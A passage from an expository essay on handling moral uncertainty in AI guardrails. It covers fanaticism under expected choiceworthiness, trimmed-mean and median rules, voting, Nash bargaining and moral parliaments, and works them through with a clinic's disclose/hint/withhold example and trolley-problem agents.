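MEC avoids the problem if the exchange rates between theories stay the same, even if they are arbitrary. Gustafsson therefore concludes that MEC might still be the best approach to moral uncertainty. This also supports using a fixed reference set for guardrails. If the clinic calculates its standard deviations once and applies them to every request, it is using MEC with constant exchange rates, whereas recalculating them for each set of candidate replies changes the rates with every request. The choice of reference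 set is still just as arbitrary, as the difference between test-result questions and general enquiries showed, but the clinic can publish fixed rates and let patients and staff object.

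## When an improbable theory controls the decision

Fixed exchange rates make maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) consistent from one request to the next, but they don't limit how high a theory's scores can go. Suppose the clinic's designer adds a fourth theory, on which betraying a patient's confidence is far worse than any wrong under the other three. The designer gives it a credence of 0.01 and multiplies the other credences by 0.99 so that all four sum to 1. The new theory scores D (disclose) at 100 and both H (hint) and W (withhold) at 0.

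| Contribution to the weighted mean | D | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three theories | 0.416 | 0.446 | 0.500 |
| Fourth theory | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.416 | 0.446 | 0.500 |

Adding the fourth theory moves D from the lowest mean risk to by far the highest, so the guardrail picks H. The designer thinks this theory is 99% likely to be false, yet any score it gave D above about 3 would have been enough to change the decision. This problem is called fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence controls the decision because it assigns enormous stakes.

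The new theory also has a smaller effect that doesn't depend on its stakes. W isn't wrong under this theory, so adding the theory lowers W's mean from 0.505 to 0.49995, and a guardrail that only filtered replies at 0.5 would now let W through.

### Stakes and fanaticism

An improbable theory can decide a case without fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2024) describes two theories with equal credence and exactly opposite scores. If a third theory with a credence of 0.01 prefers one of the options, letting that theory break the tie is reasonable. In the clinic, a score of 3 for D has a similar effect, because D led H by only 0.03.

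With a score of 100, however, the fourth theory settles the choice between D and H whatever the others imply. Even if the first three evaluators all gave D a 0 and H a 1, the most lopsided scores their scale allows, D's mean would be 1.00 and H's would be 0.99, so the guardrail would still pick H.

Lowering the improbable theory's credence doesn't solve the problem, because a higher score can offset the reduction. At a credence of 0.0001, H comes out ahead if the score for D is above about 300, and at one in a million, if it is above about 30,000. Szabo and colleagues describe fanaticism as too much sensitivity to theories' evaluations and too little to their credences. In the earlier choice between two medical supplies, by contrast, the less probable theory prevailed at a credence of 0.2 but would have lost at 0.05.

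### Infinite and lexical stakes

Some theories forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is better than not lying by 9.99, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is never permissible. If lying has a value of minus infinity on the absolutist theory, its credence-weighted sum is also minus infinity. Doug therefore must not lie, even if his credence in the absolutist theory is far below 1%, as long as it is above zero.

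Infinite disvalue also spreads to options that only risk breaking the rule. If revealing the diagnosis is infinitely bad, so is a hint with even a 1% chance of revealing it, and the sister would probably work it out from a hint. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes absolutists as accepting small risks of violating a duty for the sake of good consequences, but not large ones. It is difficult to find a value function with this pattern, because if some amount of good outweighs a small risk, a larger amount should apparently outweigh a larger risk.

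The problem is worse when two theories give infinite scores to opposite options. Suppose one theory, with credence 0.01, absolutely forbids D, and another, with credence 0.0001, absolutely forbids leaving the sister unwarned, as W does. The mean risks of D and W are then both infinite. If those were the only two replies, MEC couldn't choose between them, even though the first prohibition is a hundred times as probable as the second.

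According to MacAskill and colleagues, expected value is undefined in every real decision, because for any option one should have some credence in a theory that makes it infinitely wrong and some in a theory that makes it infinitely right. They say this "simply breaks MEC".

One repair is to choose the option for which the probability of infinite good minus the probability of infinite bad is greatest. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that this rule ignores finite values. It would rank a near-certainty of enormous suffering, with a tiny chance of infinite good and an even tinier chance of infinite bad, above a guaranteed, astronomically large finite good. Another repair uses surreal numbers, in which half of an infinite quantity is smaller than the whole. The clinic's guardrail could then rank 0.01 of an infinite wrong as worse than 0.0001 of one. But both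 are still larger than any finite wrong, so ordinary considerations still have no influence.

Lexical priority has the same result. It divides choiceworthiness into two parts, and the second matters only when options tie on the first, as in alphabetical order. If the first part records violations of an absolute duty, a credence of 0.01 in that duty is enough to put D last.

MacAskill and colleagues use lexical values in one of their replies. A lie may be equally bad under utilitarianism and absolutism, with absolutism giving very little weight to saving lives. Doug could divide his credence between this comparison and the more natural one, in which a life has the same value under both theories. In the first part of the lexical value, MacAskill and colleagues assign 99 to saving the ten lives under the new comparison and −1 to the lie under absolutism. Under MEC, Doug should then lie if his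 credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism, or about 0.01%.

That gives the intuitively right answer, but for a strange reason. The decision depends on a credence of 1% and another of about 0.01%, while the remaining 99% or so of Doug's credence could only break a tie.

Their other reply is to treat absolutist theories as ordinal and give them Borda scores. In the clinic example, the fourth theory would lower D's Borda total by only 0.02, and W would still win. This works only if the absolutist has no view about how much worse a lie is than a death, and many absolutists would say they have one.

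Designers can also put the theories themselves in lexical order. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks them by how strongly stakeholders believe them, so a less credible theory matters only when more credible ones leave a tie. This prevents fanaticism, but a slight difference in belief then gives one theory complete control. If the clinic ranked its theories this way, it would choose D, as consequentialism recommends, because belief in consequentialism is 0.40 and belief in deontology is 0.35. When two theories share a rank, the planner needs another way to choose between them.

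### A formal definition

Szabo and colleagues define fanaticism as a property of an aggregation rule, in three steps.

1. A group of theories is a *dominant subset* if removing all the other theories would leave the ranking of options unchanged, while removing the group instead would change it. The credences of the theories that remain are rescaled to sum to 1.
2. A rule is *k-fanatical*, for some k between 0 and 0.5, if one can take any theories and any options and add new theories, with a total credence of at most k, that form a dominant subset.
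3. A rule is *Pascalian*, after Pascal's Wager, if it is k-fanatical for every such k, however small.

Their example is a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains one collapsed person. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. Higher numbers are better:

| Theory | Credence | Left room | Right room |
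|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Weighted sum | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

Deontology, with a credence of 0.01, sends the robot to the right, and it is a dominant subset.

The clinic's fourth theory does not quite meet the definition, because a dominant subset must determine the whole ranking. On its own, it ties H with W, but the final ranking puts H first. The theory would qualify if it scored W at 1 instead of 0. A designer who tests a guardrail for fanaticism should therefore also check whether an improbable theory can change the winner.

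Szabo and colleagues prove that MEC is Pascalian by constructing a theory that controls the decision however small its credence. If the theory has credence c, they space its scores for successive options m/c apart, where m is larger than any difference between options in the other theories' weighted sums. MEC multiplies each score by c, which leaves gaps of m between the options, enough to outweigh all the other theories combined.

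### Trimming the extremes or taking the median

Statisticians have long known that a mean is sensitive to outliers. Szabo and colleagues therefore propose two replacements for it. The first, the highest k-trimmed mean, works as follows:

1. For each option, list the theories in order of the scores they give it.
2. Starting from the lowest score, remove theories for as long as their total credence is at most k. Do the same from the highest score.
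3. Rescale the remaining credences to sum to 1 and calculate the weighted mean.
4. Choose the option with the best mean.

With k set to 0.1, this removes the clinic's fourth theory from all three lists. The means return to 0.42 for D, 0.45 for H and 0.505 for W, and the guardrail picks D again.

The paper's formal definition omits the rescaling used in its worked example, and this can change the result. Suppose k is 0.25 and the clinic has only its original three evaluators, which all give H a 0.45. Because the scores are equal, virtue ethics could be listed last, and the rule would then remove it. Without rescaling, H's total would be 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.34, and H would beat D for no good reason.

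The choice of k also affects the outcome. With the original three evaluators, D wins at k = 0.35, because the rule removes deontology from the lists for D and W but keeps consequentialism. At k = 0.40 it removes both, leaving only virtue ethics, and W wins. Szabo and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean is not fanatical for theories with a total credence of up to k, but is fanatical for theories with a larger total. If k is 0.1, a theory with a credence of 0.11 can therefore control the decision.

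Their second rule, the highest median, trims as much as possible:

1. For each option, list the scores in order.
2. Find the score for which the theories with lower scores have a total credence of at most one half, and so do the theories with higher scores. If two scores qualify, take their average.
3. Choose the option with the best median.

In the clinic, the median risk scores are 0.40 for D, 0.45 for H and 0.30 for W, so W wins. The fourth theory doesn't change any of these medians. Even if its score for D were a million, D's median would still be 0.40.

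Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule is not k-fanatical for any k below 0.5. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a rule counts as k-fanatical only if low-credence theories could control the decision in every case. A single counterexample therefore proves that a rule isn't k-fanatical. The proof uses a case with one original theory, which keeps more than half the credence whatever theories are added.

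In other cases an improbable theory can still determine the result. The clinic's three medians are the virtue evaluator's scores, although virtue ethics has the lowest credence of the original three theories. It is a dominant subset here because its scores for D and W lie between those of the other two theories, each of which has less than half the credence. If consequentialism and deontology each had a credence of 0.495, virtue ethics would still decide the case with a credence of 0.01, even without high stakes.

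Like the max-risk rule, the median still compares the levels of different theories' scores, and this can have a perverse effect. If the designer multiplied all the deontological scores by 3, W's median would rise to 0.60 while D's stayed at 0.40. The guardrail would then choose D, the option that deontology ranks last, because the designer had given deontology larger numbers.

### What these rules can miss

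A rule that ignores extreme scores will sometimes ignore a correct warning. In the medical supplies case, choosing by the highest median, or by a trimmed mean with k at 0.2, would mean buying the cheap product however terrible the animal tests were according to the less probable theory.

Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that once one theory has more than half the credence, the other theories have no effect on the median, however high their stakes. They say this "may seem a steep price" and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise, but leave how much to trim to future work.

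Even a theory with substantial credence can lose its influence. In the clinic, deontology has a credence of 0.35, but if its score for D rose from 0.80 to 1,000, the median would stay at 0.40. This is a serious weakness in a guardrail, which people install partly to prevent rare disasters. The trimmed mean at least lets the designer limit the loss by choosing k. With k at 0.1, the designer accepts that a theory with a credence of 0.1 or less can't stop an option by itself, even if the theory is right that the option would be catastrophic.

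### Borrowing a solution from decision theory

MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that fanaticism also arises with factual uncertainty, since one shouldn't have zero credence in an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter. They expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral theories too, though they think nobody has found a wholly satisfactory one.

In decision theory, Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* defines fanaticism as the claim that for any guaranteed finite benefit, some gamble that will almost certainly yield nothing is better than that benefit. Jeffrey Sanford Russell distinguishes two ways to reject this claim, by holding that value has an upper limit or by no longer maximising expected value. Baker argues that neither is easy to apply to moral uncertainty.

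Limiting value is a problem because some credible theories, such as total utilitarianism, set no limit. A designer could write a version with a limit, but that would be a different theory, and any credence left in the original would let it control the decision again.

Another approach is to leave the theories unchanged and limit their values when combining them. Baker considers the function U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100), which levels off at 100 and −100. Suppose a moderate theory with credence 0.99999 values two options at 10 and 5, and a fanatical one with credence 0.00001 values them at 5 and 1,000,000. Their expected values are about 10 and 15, so MEC picks the second. If U is applied to each theory's values first, the expected values are about 9.97 and 5, so MEC picks the first.

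But the function also removes differences that ought to matter. In another of Baker's examples, a theory with credence 0.49 rates option A 100,000 better than option B, and a theory with credence 0.51 rates B 10,000 better than A. U turns both differences into about 100, so B wins by 51 to 49, although A has much more in its favour.

Baker also asks what happens if someone is unsure whether to use a limit at all. Weighing the two rules by the stakes under each would favour the one without a limit, since its stakes can be infinite. Fanaticism then returns in the choice of rule. Baker leaves open the possibility of avoiding this by denying that uncertainty about decision theory should affect what one does.

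These objections have less force against a guardrail than against a theory of rational choice. A designer can adopt a cap on scores as a policy without claiming that any moral theory supports it. If the clinic caps every score at 2, the fourth theory can add at most 0.02 to D's mean, and D still wins. The designer can calculate in advance that a theory with credence c can move a mean by no more than 2c. The drawback is that all wrongs above 2 get the same score.

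Adjusting the rule's attitude to risk is less promising, because the extreme scores in a guardrail usually represent wrongs. Risk aversion makes fanaticism worse by giving rare disasters extra weight. Baker notes that avoiding fanaticism about negative values requires seeking risk, and few designers would want a guardrail to do that when grave wrongs are possible.

A designer could also treat very low credences as zero. Baker lists several objections, including that a near-certain gain of a penny combined with a tiny chance of doom would count as a sure gain. Another problem for the clinic is that the result would depend on how theories are counted. With a cutoff of 0.02, a theory with a credence of 0.06 would count, but it would be ignored if the designer split it into four variants of 0.015 each.

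The designer also can't exclude high-stakes theories as known to be false. Baker thinks we don't know that absolutism is false, or that longtermism is, which gives our choices enormous stakes because they affect so many future people. We also can't rule out every amplified version of a familiar theory, since each has the same verdicts and explanations as the original. This is a problem for the advice to treat each amplification as a separate theory. If the designer moves 0.01 of deontology's credence to a version with all its scores multiplied by 100, the means become 1.21 for D, 0.90 for H and 0.70 for W, and W wins.

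In practice, a guardrail gives zero credence to every theory for which nobody built an evaluator. This keeps many fanatical theories out, but someone should be able to defend that choice. MacAskill and colleagues reject giving absolutism zero credence because doing so would mean that no evidence could change one's mind about it.

### Normalising the scores

Rescaling every theory to the same spread removes fanaticism in the clinic example. With variance normalisation over the three replies, the fourth theory contributes only −0.014 to D's total and 0.007 to each of the others. W still has the highest total, as it did without the fourth theory.

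The theory's contribution would be the same if it scored D at a million or at 0.01. Baker objects that this insensitivity to stakes is too serious a drawback. Imagine someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that advises people to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should spend much more on helping others than on bowling, but normalisation gives the two views equal influence.

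The objection assumes that we can compare the stakes of the two views. MacAskill and colleagues recommend normalisation only where such comparisons are impossible, so they could agree with Baker about this case. But normalisation then fails as a general solution to fanaticism, because they can't use it when a fanatical theory's stakes are comparable with the others', which is when fanaticism causes trouble.

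Using a broad reference set restores some sensitivity to stakes, but also some of the danger. Suppose the clinic uses its thousand past questions about test results, with the invented standard deviations given earlier, and the fourth theory scores each reply at either 0 or 100. The fewer replies it scores at 0, the smaller its standard deviation and the more each 0 counts. If it scores fewer than about nine replies in a thousand at 0, its 0 for D makes H win even at a credence of 0.01.

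### Accepting the result

The remaining reply is to accept that improbable theories should sometimes control decisions. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defends the corresponding view in decision theory, that a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives can be better than saving one life for certain.

*Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) extends the argument to people who are unsure whether value has a limit. To someone who thinks a limit is 50% likely, getting 10 billion units of value if there is no limit seems better than getting 50,000 units if there is one. A minuscule chance of infinite value if there is no limit is better still. Since "better than" is transitive, that minuscule chance is also better than the 50,000 units.

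This argument gives the clinic's fourth theory little support. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that it extends to conflicts between deontology and consequentialism, because they value different kinds of things. A commenter on the essay, Michael O'Connor, rejects even the original version, arguing that it assumes a common numerical scale for value.

Baker points out that if we accepted fanaticism, finding the theory with the highest stakes would become a top priority, and the search would lead into comparative religion and mysticism. Fanaticism would also make a guardrail insecure, because anyone who could get a theory admitted at any credence above zero, with no cap on its scores, could control what the system does.

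Baker concludes that MEC is much less plausible than rivals that avoid fanaticism, such as My Favourite Theory. But those rivals have their own problems, as Gustafsson's argument about the bold and safe options showed.

### Vetoes without high stakes

An improbable theory can block an action more easily under the max-risk rule than under MEC, because a score of only 0.51 from a theory with a credence of 0.01 is enough to block D. Capping scores doesn't prevent this unless the cap is at or below the threshold, and then the guardrail never blocks anything.

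The max-risk rule is safer when the extreme score favors an option. Suppose W is enormously good under the fourth theory, with a risk score of −100. W's weighted mean falls to about −0.50, so MEC picks W. Under the max-risk rule, W's highest score is still 0.90, so the guardrail still blocks it, because a high enough score from one theory blocks an option however low the other scores are.

This protection disappears when the guardrail has to choose the least bad option instead of blocking them all. Szabo and colleagues prove that maximin, the same rule for scores where higher is better, is Pascalian too. An optimistic theory has no effect on its choice, but a theory that rates every option lower than the others do determines it. Suppose the clinic's fourth theory scores D and H at 1 and W at 0.95, all within the normal range. W then has the lowest maximum score, so the guardrail chooses it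 over H, which the original three evaluators all scored at 0.45.

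## Voting, bargaining and moral parliaments

If each theory gets votes in proportion to its credence, more extreme scores don't give it more votes. A theory with a credence of 0.01 has 1% of the votes, whether it rates an option as slightly wrong or monstrous.

In plurality voting, each theory's whole credence goes to the option it ranks first, and the option with the highest total wins. When every theory has a single best option, this gives the same result as My Favourite Option, so in the clinic case W (withhold) beats D (disclose) by 0.60 to 0.40, and H (hint) gets 0.

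A guardrail that filters replies can instead hold a yes-or-no vote on each one. Under majority voting, it blocks a reply if the theories that score it above the threshold have more than half the total credence. In the clinic case, the objection with the most credence behind it is consequentialism's objection to W, at 0.40, so the guardrail permits all three replies. It also permitted all three when blocking a reply required two objections.

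Both kinds of vote discard the strength of each objection. The consequentialist score for W could fall from 0.90 to 0.51 or rise to 1 without changing either result. The virtue evaluator rates the three replies most alike, yet a smaller change in one of its scores would change the plurality result. If it lowered its score for D from 0.40 to 0.29, just below its 0.30 for W, D would win by 0.65 to 0.35.

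Plurality voting can also split support between similar options. Suppose the assistant drafts two versions of W, one brief and one apologetic. If deontology ranks the brief version first and virtue ethics ranks the apologetic one first, D wins with 0.40, against 0.35 for the brief version and 0.25 for the apologetic one.

With either vote, a theory with a credence of 0.51 wins every time. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares this to the tyranny of the majority in politics.

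### Voting with a budget

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman tested two voting systems that can partly account for how strongly each theory prefers an option. This was early work with toy agents, which were small neural networks moving around a grid, and they trained each variant only once.

The grids are versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley heads for X people, with X between 1 and 10. The agent can stand on a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it hits one bystander, or two in the "double" version. In the double version the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm that the agent causes and treats pushing as worse than switching. Higher numbers are better:

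| Problem and theory | Switch | Push | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, utilitarianism | −1 | | −X | |
| Classic, deontology | −1 | | 0 | |
| Double, utilitarianism | −2 | −1 | −X | |
| Double, deontology | −1 | −4 | 0 | |
| Doomsday, utilitarianism | −1 | | −X | −300 |
| Doomsday, deontology | −1 | | 0 | −10 |

In the first system, Nash voting, a separate network votes on behalf of each theory, and all the networks start with the same budget. At each step, a network can vote for or against each action with any strength, and stronger votes use up more of its budget. The system multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each network learns to vote in the way that gets the best results by its theory's measure. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its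 own strategy.

In the classic problem, the theory with the higher credence won whatever the value of X. With only one decision to make, saving votes had no benefit, so each theory cast all its votes for its favourite action. In the clinic, a single Nash vote would likewise select W by 0.60 to 0.40.

Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent two trolley problems in a row, with one voting budget for both and the second problem's X unknown at first. The first decision became somewhat sensitive to the stakes, because a theory with little at stake in it could save votes for the second.

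In the double problem, switching is the natural compromise, but Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artefacts. It chose the option favoured by whichever theory had slightly more credence, either pushing or doing nothing. The agent sometimes switched after training in which neither network had information about the kind of opponent it faced, which suggests that tactical voting partly caused the failure to compromise.

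The second system, variance voting, prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes from each theory's values. It divides those values by their standard deviation, as variance normalisation does, but first averages the variance over all the situations the agent meets. A theory's votes therefore count for more in situations where, by its values, more is at stake than usual.

In a simplified calculation that treats the classic problem as a single choice between two outcomes, the standard deviations are about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. The agent switches only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.84 when X is 2, but a credence above 0.37 is enough when X is 10. In the experiments, variance voting was also sensitive to the stakes, and in the double problem it chose the compromise when the two credences were close.

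The "doomsday" problem adds an action that harms a huge number of people. Both theories rank it last and the agent never chose it, but adding it often changed the agent's choice from switching to doing nothing. In the simplified calculation, it raises utilitarianism's standard deviation from 2.6 to about 140, but deontology's only from 0.5 to 4.5. With X at 10, switching then requires a credence in utilitarianism of about 0.78 instead of 0.37. Nash voting did not have this problem, because no theory needed to use votes against an action that none of them favored.

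A guardrail that compares drafts from a language model could easily encounter a doomsday option. W wins under variance normalisation over the clinic's three replies. Suppose the assistant also drafts P, which posts the patient's file online, and the consequentialist, deontological and virtue evaluators score it 0.90, 1 and 1 respectively. Adding P greatly widens the spread of the virtue evaluator's scores, so its slight preference for W loses most of its influence. D then wins, which means that a draft the guardrail would never send has led it to disclose the diagnosis.

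Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest, as a partial remedy, measuring spread only over options on the Pareto frontier. An option is off the frontier if some alternative is better on at least one theory and no worse on any. This restriction excludes both P and the doomsday action, but it wouldn't exclude a terrible draft that one eccentric theory ranked first.

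Ecoffet and Lehman also describe an "illusion of control" that matters for guardrails on agents that act in several steps. Some standard training methods estimate an action's value assuming that the same theory will choose every later action. In one of their grids, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push him. A utilitarian evaluator trained this way could rate the lie highly because the push would save X people, but deontology could then block the push, so the agent would have lied without saving them. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by training each theory's estimates on the actions the combined system actually takes.

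### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

Bargaining theory studies which agreement parties will reach when several would benefit them all. Its standard solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, chooses the option with the largest product of the parties' gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply it to moral theories, with credences p₁ to pₙ as exponents:

N(a) = (u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

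Here uᵢ(a) is the value of option a on theory i. The numbers d₁ to dₙ are the disagreement point, which is the value on each theory of the outcome if the parties reach no agreement. An option that is worse than this on even one theory is excluded.

An example from Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, shows how the product differs from a sum. Three groups of equal size would save these amounts, in dollars, on a medical visit:

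| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding the gains favours proposal two, while multiplying them favours proposal three. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains, so an extra dollar counts for less the more a group already has. Moore and colleagues place both rules in a family with one setting for aversion to inequality. At 0 the rule is the sum, at 1 it is the product, and as the setting approaches infinity the result depends only on the worst-off group, much as the max-risk rule depends only on the worst score.

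Doubling all of a theory's values, including its disagreement value, can change the ranking by sum but not the ranking by product, because it multiplies every option's product by the same factor. A designer who uses the product therefore needs no exchange rate between deontology and consequentialism. Splitting a theory into two identical halves doesn't change the ranking by product either, because the halves' exponents add up to the original exponent.

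But the designer does need a disagreement point, and moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what happens if talks fail. The candidates that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider include each theory's worst available value and the result of doing nothing. In the clinic case, where a gain is the amount by which a reply lowers a theory's risk score, the choice decides the outcome:

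| Disagreement point | D | H | W | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A score of 1 on every theory | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.34 | H |
| Each theory's worst score for the three replies | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Silence, which is W | Out | Out | 0 | W |

In the first row, H has the highest product, although D has the highest average of the same scores. In the second, every reply is the worst option under at least one theory, so every product is zero. In the third, deontology and virtue ethics both rank silence above every alternative, so neither would gain from an agreement.

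The product can also give an improbable theory a veto. Suppose the first row had a fourth theory, with a credence of 0.01, that gave H a risk score of 0.99 and the other replies 0. H's product would fall only to 0.53, and H would still win. If the theory's score for H were 1, H's product would be zero and the guardrail would disclose the diagnosis. A designer can avoid this by setting the disagreement point at a risk score above the highest an evaluator can give, such as 1.1.

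### Compromises and coin tosses

Bargaining can favour compromises that maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) could never select. Suppose two theories value options A, B and C at (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). Whatever the credences and the exchange rate between the theories, either A or C has higher expected choiceworthiness than B. With equal credences and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash product is 0.4 for B and 0 for the other two, so bargaining selects B. Newberry and Ord count MEC's tendency towards extremes against it.

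However, the bargaining model allows lotteries. A fair coin toss between A and C has an expected value of 0.5 on each theory, which is better than B. In the second row of the clinic table, where no single reply had a positive product, the best lottery is to disclose the diagnosis with a probability of about 0.45 and withhold it otherwise.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious oddity. They describe James, who is torn between a poverty charity and an animal charity and wants to split his money between them. The Nash product can justify the split, but it then gives an equally high score to a weighted coin toss that sends the whole sum to one charity. They doubt that people like James would be just as happy to toss the coin. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant say in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something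 like splitting in proportion to credence. A diagnosis is harder to divide than a budget, and H is the closest the clinic can get to a split.

The result can also depend on whether the theories settle decisions one at a time or together. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give money either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. Her credence is split equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality, whose values come first and second in each pair:

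| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

Under total utilitarianism, what matters most is where Jenny gives the money, while under common-sense morality it is whether she kills. If she treats the decisions together, the obvious bargain is to let two die and spend the money on extinction risk. If she treats them separately, the Nash solution, with each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point, is to toss a fair coin for each. She then has a one-in-four chance of killing someone and giving to the homeless, which rates −9 on both theories. A guardrail that settles every request separately also risks combinations that both theories rate badly, and no one can build a guardrail that settles every possible request at once. Partly because of this problem, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively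 prefer at least one version of MEC.

### Which compromise people prefer

Moore and colleagues tested whether people's intuitions favour the sum or the product. They asked US adults to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equal groups, and to choose the "best compromise". The proposals changed waiting times, travel times, years of life or costs. In the main set, every outcome was 1, 51 or 101. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart whose areas represented the sums, one whose volumes represented the products, or both.

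When the two rules disagreed, participants clearly favoured the product. With no chart, 116 of 216 responses matched the product and 37 matched the sum. With charts, between 145 and 165 matched the product, and even people who saw only the chart designed around sums favoured it. The product also did better than both a rule based only on the worst-off group and a sum with a penalty for inequality.

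The result without charts is weaker than it looks, because even when both rules recommended the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses chose it, not far above the 44 expected from guessing. With charts, between 85 and 100 did. The wording may matter too, because someone asked for the best compromise might pick an even split that they wouldn't call the morally best option. The groups in the study were also people, who can have a claim to fair treatment, and it is much less clear that an ethical theory such as consequentialism has one.

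GPT-4, which read descriptions of the calculations instead of seeing charts, also favoured the product when the rules disagreed. But when the rules agreed, its answers in the main set beat chance only if it had read the steps for the product. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models performed closer to chance. All these models are far less capable than today's best models, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would combine theories.

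The choice between the rules may rarely matter in practice. Moore and colleagues applied both to Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists weighted values for and against actions, as a panel of evaluators might. The rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%. They disagreed in about 17% of randomly generated scenarios with outcomes from 1 to 101.

### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom described a less mathematical form of bargaining in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and one should do what the parliament decides. A theory's delegates, even if few, can win on the issues they care about most by conceding others. In Bostrom's example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly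 but give part of their income to research on existential risks.

Newberry and Ord develop the idea of a moral parliament and suggest proportional-chances voting. After negotiating, each delegate votes for one option, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Under plurality voting, a party with 51 of 100 delegates can ignore the rest. Under proportional chances, the other 49 have a 49% chance of getting what they want if they vote together, so the majority has a reason to offer them a compromise they prefer to that chance.

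This negotiation distinguishes the proposal from a random dictator, which lets a randomly drawn theory decide. Ecoffet and Lehman give a case in which three options are worth 0, 99 and 100 under one theory and 100, 99 and 0 under another. A random dictator never picks the middle option, though delegates who bargained first would almost certainly agree on it.

The clinic's parliament has 40 consequentialist delegates, 35 deontological ones and 25 from virtue ethics. The table shows the expected risk score on each theory, if votes are chances, for three possible deals:

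| Deal | Votes | Consequentialist | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | D 40, W 60 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Consequentialists and deontologists back H | H 75, W 25 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Consequentialists and virtue ethicists back D | D 65, W 35 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Without a deal, the consequentialists and deontologists each face a large chance of the reply they like least. Both do better by backing H, so the lottery encourages compromise. But the virtue ethicists, who like H least, can then offer the consequentialists a better deal on D. The deontologists can then persuade the virtue ethicists to return to W, which both groups prefer to D, and the bargaining starts over. The parliament needs a rule for who makes offers and when talks end, and that rule could decide which reply gets the most votes.

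Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the parliament is underspecified and that fully specifying it may be as hard as working out the ideal system of government. Their worked example is also informal. Kira is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. Her favourite theory recommends the pie, and the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. They expect her parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. That choice seems sensible, but their prediction rests on a guess about how the delegates would bargain.

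### Deciding by lot

A real guardrail could use the lottery itself, but this would be hard to defend. If the delegates made no deal, the clinic's assistant would disclose the diagnosis four times in ten. Two patients who had asked for the same confidentiality could be treated differently by chance, and the clinic couldn't give the unlucky one a reason for the difference. The sister could also keep asking. With a fresh draw each time, the chance of at least one disclosure in five attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

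Drawing lots also makes very improbable theories dangerous again. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a "doomsday button", such as an action that shuts down the internet forever. Only a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours pressing it. If the agent draws lots for every decision and the other delegates can't bargain with this theory's delegate to leave the button alone, the agent has a 63% chance of pressing it within a thousand draws. Drawing once, before deployment, would reduce the danger. But many teams might deploy such agents, and each change to the credences would require another draw.

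Bostrom proposes the same solution as Newberry and Ord. The delegates bargain as if the vote were a lottery, but the parliament always takes the option with the most votes. This removes the randomness and keeps the incentive to compromise, but it requires deceiving the delegates. In the clinic, the deontologists might agree to H because they fear a 40% chance of D. If they had known the real rule, they would have stayed with W and won with 60 votes.

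In a thought experiment, the philosopher can stipulate that the delegates don't know. A designer who uses language models as delegates can't be sure of this, because the proposal is public and a model may have been trained on it. The designer could instead calculate what the delegates would agree to under a stated bargaining rule, but the result would depend on that rule and on the disagreement point.

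### Parliaments of language models

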